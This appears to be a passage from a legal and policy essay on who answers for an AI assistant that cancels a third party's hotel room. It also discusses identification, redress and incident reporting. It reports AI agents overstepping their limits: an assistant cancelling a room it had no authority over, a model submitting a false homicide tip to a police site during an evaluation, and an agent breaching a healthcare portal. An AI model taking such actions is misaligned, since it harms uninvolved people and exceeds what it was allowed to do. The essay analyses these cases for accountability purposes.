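Ben's notice leaves out Ana's flights and budget, which he doesn't need to make his claim. It names her because the two already share the trip. If they were strangers, the company could withhold her name at first and handle his claim itself.

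### Whether people can use an account like this

The company could have sent Ana every step the assistant took. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for something similar, showing users each action as it happens. They argue that there are too many steps to review, which burdens people and may make them less willing to oversee the agent at all. They make this argument in a position paper and didn't test it on users, but it fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that volunteers given approval prompts still approved many forbidden requests after seeing the full log.

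Jang and Sundar would explain to people what the system did, what it was unsure of, and how several agents reached a joint result. They include the last because people tend to treat agreement among agents as a sign that the result is right. If the company told Ana that three separate models had approved the cancellation, the decision would sound well founded, even if all three had worked from the same input without Ben's name in it. Jang and Sundar also want users to choose which explanations they see, and to see the planned steps beforehand when a mistake would be serious. Seeing "cancel Ben's room, fee €120" at 18:09 would have helped Ana far more than any notice on Wednesday.

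Another way to judge an explanation is by what its reader can do with it. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in computer science courses. Each looked at a mock screen and talked through what they would do. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take based on it. Some actions were on the screen, such as opening a patient's record, others were elsewhere, such as phoning a pharmacist, and some were only changes in what the person thought. One doctor, asked what they would do with a list of the variables the model had used, could think only of trusting the application more.

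That last answer should worry anyone who writes these notices, since an explanation that only makes Ben trust the company has done nothing for him. Each part of his notice should lead somewhere:

| What the notice tells Ben | What he can do with it |
|---|---|
| The assistant was acting for Ana | Ask Ana what she told it |
| He had not given permission | Reject any suggestion that he agreed |
| The hotel kept €120 | Claim that amount |
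| His case number and the reviewer | Get someone to check the records |

Ben can't use the hash of the previous log entry, but his reviewer can, so it belongs in the file and not in the notice.

The interviews show what professionals expect to do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward. Mansi and colleagues also interviewed the people who would use the system, not the patients and students its decisions would affect. Ben is in the patients' position. One could test whether his notice works by giving it to people who have never used the assistant and asking them who allowed the cancellation, on whose behalf, and what they would do next.

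### Where Ben starts

So far Ben has had more help than he could normally expect. Without the notice, he has only an email from the hotel. The hotel tells him that the cancellation came through the travel site. If the assistant was using Ana's login, the travel site's log contains only her name, and Ben will reasonably conclude that she cancelled his room herself. Ana can correct him because she is his friend, but a stranger to her might never learn that an agent was involved.

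Ben also has no records of his own to compare with anyone else's. Ana can look up what she typed and which plan she approved. Ben can ask the hotel and the travel site for the personal data they hold about him, but Ana's instructions to her assistant are mostly her data, not his.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them, and that some who suffer harm can't get redress because no single body coordinates the regulators. The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Someone in Ben's position could identify the right company and then be told that its contract makes another company responsible.

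### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

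The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date as 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police then searched the site's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to a detective.

Anthropic did grant authority here, and the wording may even have covered the tip, since carrying out tasks on random web pages will sometimes mean filling in forms. But that grant gave no authority towards the police, because Anthropic had no more right to authorise a false tip than Ana had to authorise cancelling Ben's room. Anthropic acknowledges this in general terms in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), where one of the four categories of unintended action is submitting a sensitive form on a real website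 "when it should not have".

Anthropic describes the impact of the cases in its report as minimal. That fits this case, because the site's spam filter kept the tip from reaching the police. If the tip had got through, a detective would have had no obvious reason to suspect that software wrote it, and might have spent days on it or called the victim's family.

The police's only evidence was the tip, and apparently nothing on it led back to Anthropic. Anthropic had everything else, including the instruction, the model's version and the log. Anthropic's report doesn't name the organisations involved and omits some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders still have to take much of the account on trust.

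### Identification, a contact and a reviewer

Both Ben and the police needed to know whose agent had acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this the problem of "thin" identity, which means tying every AI action to some human principal. They argue that it comes before any question of liability. In their opening story, set in 2030, a homeowner lets an assistant speed up the home's slow internet. Seventeen copies of the assistant work with several other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that authorised the connection.

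Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It would act only through a digital certificate, so anything done with the certificate would be traceable to the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will have to require this because voluntary adoption won't be enough. They also want "thick" identity, which would distinguish one AI agent from another so that the law could penalise the agents directly. Thin identity is enough for Ben, who only needs to find a person or company to claim €120 from.

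An ordinary signed token would already give Ben much of the information he needs. If the travel site's log had read "assistant, acting for Ana, run by this company", he could have gone straight to the company. The Philadelphia case is harder because a web form for tips has no field for an agent's credentials, and a tip line can't demand identification when some genuine witnesses will only come forward anonymously. A model that does something unintended also can't be relied on to identify itself, so the software that connects the agent to the internet would have to add the identification to every request. Websites would also need a standard way to read it.

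The identification should lead to a contact who has to reply and can act quickly, because a name is of little use if nobody answers. A hotel might reinstate Ben's room within the hour but not a week later, when it has let the room to someone else. The contact should be the company that runs the agent, whatever its contracts with the model's developer say. The companies can divide the cost afterwards, and Ben shouldn't have to work out how.

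The contact works for the company whose system failed, so Ben also needs an independent reviewer, like the auditor who could search the log for Nadia. The review has to be cheap because the dispute is over €120. Records as good as Ana's could keep it cheap, since the reviewer has five claims to test and software can do most of the comparing. Reviewing the permission checker would cost more because of the 40 reruns and the argument about what Ana's sentence meant.

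Recent proposals mostly concern a different kind of review. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the public did not hear of it until September. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), a parliamentary committee responded in October by advising the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

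On 10 November, Australia announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. Later that month, the committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. None of them is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

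A duty to report hacks would have exposed the health portal incident sooner. It might not have covered the Philadelphia tip, because filling in a public form isn't hacking, and it would not cover Ben's room. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats incident reporting, independent verification, and liability and redress as separate gaps. It is right to separate them, because a regulator that receives every incident report may learn a lot about agents even if nobody is required to write to Ben.

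### Who has to prove authority

If nobody settles with Ben, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. He can easily show that he paid for the room and that someone cancelled it, but not what Ana told her assistant. If the law required him to prove that the assistant lacked authority, he would probably lose because he lacks the records, even if his claim were sound.

Agency law helps Ben because American courts normally require the party relying on an agency relationship to prove that it existed. If the hotel wants to keep the €120 because someone acting for Ben cancelled, it has to prove that they were acting for him. The hotel would have no evidence of actual authority, but it might succeed with apparent authority by arguing that Ben put the booking where other people could cancel it and that the hotel reasonably relied on that. It couldn't rely on the assistant's assurance that it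 had authority.

Statutes on electronic agents deal mainly with the person who uses one. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The new hotel could therefore hold Ana to her €220 booking by producing a valid token. These rules don't make the assistant an agent of Ben's. The Act also lets people undo some of their own mistakes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but Ana would have trouble using that provision because her own agent made the mistake.

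Payment law is stricter with banks. If a customer disputes an electronic transfer, US law makes the bank prove that the customer authorised it, much as EU law makes the provider prove authentication. But Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, has a large exception for delegation. A customer who gives someone a debit card or code bears the loss if that person spends more than agreed, unless the customer has told the bank that the person may no longer use the account. The rule refers to a "person", and it is unclear whether that includes software. If it does, and Ana had given the assistant her debit card and it had spent €900, her bank could refuse to refund the amount above the €600 her grant allowed.

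US law counts a credit card use as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so the dispute again depends on agency law. But the card issuer, which keeps the records, has to prove that the use was authorised.

None of these payment rules gets Ben his money. He authorised the €240 himself, and his complaint is that the hotel kept half of it after a cancellation he didn't make.

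Courts have been unreceptive when companies deny responsibility for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The small-claims decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information and took no action. Still, the company that runs Ana's assistant would be unwise to tell Ben that the assistant, rather than the company, is responsible.

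The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent suggests instead that the action was Ana's. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, then Ana is the one who cancelled Ben's room, using the assistant as her tool. But the customers in that case were using their own accounts, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a user's agent disposes of something that belongs to a third party.

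These rules leave a practical gap, because a burden of proof helps Ben only once he has found someone to sue. A sensible addition would require an operator who can't produce a decision record to accept the affected person's version of what its agent was allowed to do. This would be hard on a small company whose disk had failed, but the company chose whether and how to keep the record, and Ben had no say in it. The rule would also give every operator a reason to keep one.

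On the full records, Ben should get his €120 back. If the hotel can rely on apparent authority, he can claim the money from Ana, who set the assistant to work, or from the company whose system never checked whose room it was. If the written rule permitted the cancellation, Ana would have a strong claim to recover the money from the company, because the company left that gap in the rule. If the permission checker allowed it instead, the company would reply that her sentence was ambiguous, and the two might share the loss. If Ana pays Ben and recovers nothing, changing the trip will have cost her €650, €50 more than she told the assistant it could spend.
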